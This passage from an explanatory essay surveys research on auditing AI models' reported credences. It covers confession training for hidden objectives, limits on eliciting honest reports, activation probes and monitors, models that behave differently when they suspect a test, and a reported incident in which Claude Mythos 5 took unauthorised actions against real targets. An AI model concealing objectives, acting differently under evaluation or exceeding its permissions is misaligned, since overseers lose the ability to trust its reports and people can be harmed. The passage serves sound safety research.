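The original model always denied having a hidden objective. The retrained model nearly always admitted it when it had one, and confessed falsely at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives caught with the share of confessions that are true, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

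Li and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on questions of value, where nobody can supply the correct answers. They used questions so hard that the model consistently got them wrong, usually with the same answer each time. Training the model to admit that these answers were false mostly removed its new honesty about hidden objectives, but training it to stand by what it believed brought much of that honesty back. Honesty training may therefore require knowing only what the model believes, not what is true, although the researchers still had to infer those beliefs from its repeated answers.

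These objectives were written in the model's instructions, so it only had to repeat what it had read to confess. It did so whether or not it had achieved the objective. Li and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to objectives a model acquires in training, which it might pursue without being able to describe them.

A model's stated confidence needs further validation. Researchers can check a confession of a secret preference for American Airlines against the model's instructions, but they have no text to compare with a report of 75% confidence that only animal suffering matters. Training on yes-or-no admissions might also teach a model to admit that it has doubts without teaching it to say how large they are.

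Researchers could first test the method on credences they have supplied themselves. They could instruct one copy of a model to act as Model A, another as B and another as D, tell each to conceal its reasoning, and see whether the retrained copies report 75%, 50% and no doubt. They could then train the credences in without stating them in the prompt. The method would not deserve much trust on a model whose credence nobody knows until it had worked in both cases.

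The retraining might itself change how confident a model is in its goals, since it made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow its developer's instructions when a user contradicted them (compliance fell from 72% to 61%). Li and colleagues also tried retraining only a copy of the model and questioning the copy about a transcript of the original's work. This still caught most hidden objectives. But A and B would produce the same transcript when dividing their hours, so a copy could tell them apart only if it still had the original's credences.

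Pressure to confess can also produce false confessions. One of the tools in *AuditBench* shifts a model's internal activity towards the pattern that accompanies honest answers. Models treated this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Under similar pressure, Model D might report a doubt it doesn't have.

### Why rewards cannot guarantee honest reports

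In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on training for honesty. In one of their examples, developers train an AI to say whether code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. Suppose the engineer is always right about the training code. An AI that reports what it believes about the code will get full marks, but so will one that predicts what the engineer will think. The two AIs give different answers only about code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training contains none.

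The theorem makes this general. Suppose that

- the evaluator rewards answers that match their own best guess;
- they make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere;
- the training method has no preference among agents that do perfectly in training.

The method may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest agent. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every *robustly capable* agent simulates the evaluator. A robustly capable agent is one that earns the highest possible reward however its environment changes.

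The proofs assume, for simplicity, that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same set of variables, that every question is about the value of one of those variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. The companion theorem also requires that the agent's answers affect only its reward.

The main theorem shows only that training may go wrong, not how often. Real training methods may also favour some solutions, perhaps including honest ones, over others. The theorem covers methods that depend only on the agent's behaviour, so it leaves open whether developers could do better by using internal evidence.

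The theorem's favourable case requires an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training, which is hard to arrange for questions of value. Developers can check a model's answers about code, but not its answer about whether only animal suffering matters. They could reward honesty about facts and hope that it extends to values, but according to the theorem they can't count on that. If they rewarded the moral answers that seemed right to them, the model might learn to report the credence they expected a sensible model to have.

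Even a perfect solution would not separate A from B. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it is the one to which the agent assigns the highest probability. When asked which goal is right, A must therefore name animal suffering to be honest, while B could name either goal because it assigns them equal probability. If B names animal suffering, its answer does not help the auditor distinguish it from A. Model D would stand out if the question allowed the answer "both".

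They acknowledge that one could ask the model for a credence instead, which would require a different definition of honesty. They also distinguish their problem from the one scoring rules address, because developers want a model to be honest even when nobody will reward it.

### Reading beliefs from internal activity

When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can train a small program, called a *probe*, to predict some fact from these activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact, and the researchers may interpret the probe's output as the model's belief.

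Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, combined probes with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks like what an auditor needs. They studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b over 200 attempts and 3,194 decisions in a small text grid, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. Probes estimated the model's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. IRL estimated how much it valued each state from the moves it chose.

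They used the two estimates to divide the shortfall in each move into two parts. The *belief–action gap* is what the model loses by not choosing the best move given its beliefs. The *value of perfect information* is what it could gain by also knowing the true state. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to being in square 1, where going left is worth 1 and going right nothing, and a 40% chance to being in square 2, where going right is worth 2 and going left nothing. Going left has an expected value of 0.6 and going right 0.8, so if the model goes left, the belief–action gap is 0.2. Knowing the square would give it 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 on average, which is 0.6 more than going right, so the value of perfect information is 0.6.

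The table compares moves the model made after reasoning with moves the researchers forced it to make straight away. All values are averages over the 3,194 decisions.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total shortfall | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to those implied by its estimated beliefs and values, even though the probes' accuracy at identifying the model's square fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that some failures come from how a model uses information, not from a lack of it.

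The estimated values are weak evidence about what the model wants. They predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues also assumed, when fitting the values, that the model knew its true state. If the model went the wrong way because it was mistaken about its location, the method could attribute the error to its values.

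An earlier study by an overlapping group, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), shows how beliefs can explain apparent failures to pursue a goal. The researchers had the same model navigate grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. They used probes to reconstruct its internal map of each grid, then checked whether its moves made sense on that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. An observer who saw only the moves might have concluded that the model cared less about reaching the goal than it did.

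The maps were rough, though. A typical probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, and 87% of the model's moves were right for the real grid, against 82.5% for the reconstructed one. Some of the model's apparent mistakes about the grid may have been errors by the probe.

In another test, Arghal and colleagues put a key in a grid with no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It might have suspected that the key would be needed, or it might have given some weight to collecting keys. They suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which could explain either possibility.

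The beliefs in both studies are about the world, and neither study measures the model's credence that its goal is worth reaching. If the model had doubts about its goal, each number that Okcu and colleagues infer for a state would be a credence multiplied by a weight.

Extending the method to values would require a different way to train the probe. In the grid, researchers know the model's true position at every step, and the position changes often enough for a probe to learn the pattern. The true value hypothesis is unknown and never changes. Researchers could instead tell a model to suppose various credences, train a probe to recover the stated number, and then use the probe when no number is given. This would work only if the model represents its own credence the same way it represents a supposed one.

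The auditor would also have to show that the model uses the number. Okcu and colleagues could use a set of activations to predict quite well how decided the model was, but their targeted edits to those activations rarely changed its move. Pushing the activations in the direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same as a random push. But when they added a sentence to the model's written reasoning saying that its second choice was correct, the model usually switched to that choice.

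An edit that did control credence would distinguish A from B. If an auditor set the credences to 0.5 each without affecting the weights, A would move to 50/50 and B would stay at 75/25. This is the stipulated-odds test, except that the auditor doesn't have to trust the model to go along with a supposition. The auditor would still have to show that the edit hadn't changed the weights.

### Testing a detector without known cases

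To test whether a probe or an interview can detect a false report of confidence, researchers need examples of reports they know to be false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack such examples for deception in general. Calling a statement strategically deceptive requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and for current models there may be no clear answer about either.

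A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. We can investigate by watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a language model that says it is unsure about ethics could be reporting a doubt, or it could have learned that people like modest answers. An auditor can check whether the stated doubt shrinks when the model sees relevant evidence, and whether the model would give up any hours to get more evidence.

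Smith and colleagues also ask whether a model playing a deceptive character is really deceiving anyone. The same question arises for the models in *AuditBench*, which learned to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. A model trained to act as A might have A's credence, or it might be playing a character who has that credence.

A third difficulty is that a prompt meant to make a model lie can instead change what it believes. If a model reports 75% confidence in one conversation and 50% in another, one report may be false, or each may have been accurate when the model gave it. Training models to have particular credences would help researchers test their tools, but Smith and colleagues argue that establishing what such a model believes is about as hard as establishing what an ordinary model believes.

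### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks someone is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Models don't always mention such suspicions. In tests cited by IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

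The suspicion alone need not distort the running example. If a model thinks there is an 80% chance that its hours are fictional, progress on both goals is worth a fifth as much to it, and it still divides the hours 75/25. The distortion comes from caring about how the test turns out. Suppose that, in a test, the model would want to look balanced and would prefer an even split. It then chooses a compromise:

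$$x_1 = 100\,(0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 0.5) = 55$$

Both A and B would choose 55/45. If they were told to suppose that each hypothesis has a 50% chance, A would choose 50/50 and B would stay at 55/45. The auditor would still infer a credence of 0.5 for B, but would infer 0.55 for A instead of 0.75. The models would look more alike the more certain they were that they were in a test.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Claude does not yet do this. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 in audit conversations and found signs in 43% of them that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how the choices changed, or by how much. An auditor would need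 both facts to correct an estimate like the 0.55 above.

A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also make its harmful behaviour ambiguous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise run by AISI. A model may attack targets because it thinks they are probably simulated, even if it cares a great deal about not harming people, or because it cares very little, even if it thinks they are probably real. Expected harm is again the product of a credence and a weight, in this case the model's credence that the people are real and the weight it gives to harming them.

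Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to try to find out whether the model attacked because it believed its targets were simulated or because it gave little weight to the harm. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. This is evidence that it gave little weight to the harm, but it is not conclusive, because the model's belief while attacking may differ from its belief when answering a question. The poor justifications suggest that the decision to attack could even have caused the belief, in which case the belief and the weight on harm are not independent.

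Newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested.

### How far auditors can rely on internal tools

Tools that read activations might settle such disagreements, since they can detect suspicions that a model does not write down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's team now concentrates on uses that could help safety work within about 18 months. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so auditors may learn less from what it writes.

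The team long aimed for a complete account of how models work, but this has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into ordinary text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

A monitor can be useful without being very precise, because people can investigate whatever it flags. Separating A from B requires an accurate estimate of credence. Suppose an internal tool put a model's credence at 0.65, plus or minus 0.15. That range includes both A's 0.75 and B's 0.5. If the model divides its hours 75/25, the ratio of its weights could be anywhere from 3:1, as for B, to 0.75:1, which would mean that slightly more was at stake under the other hypothesis.
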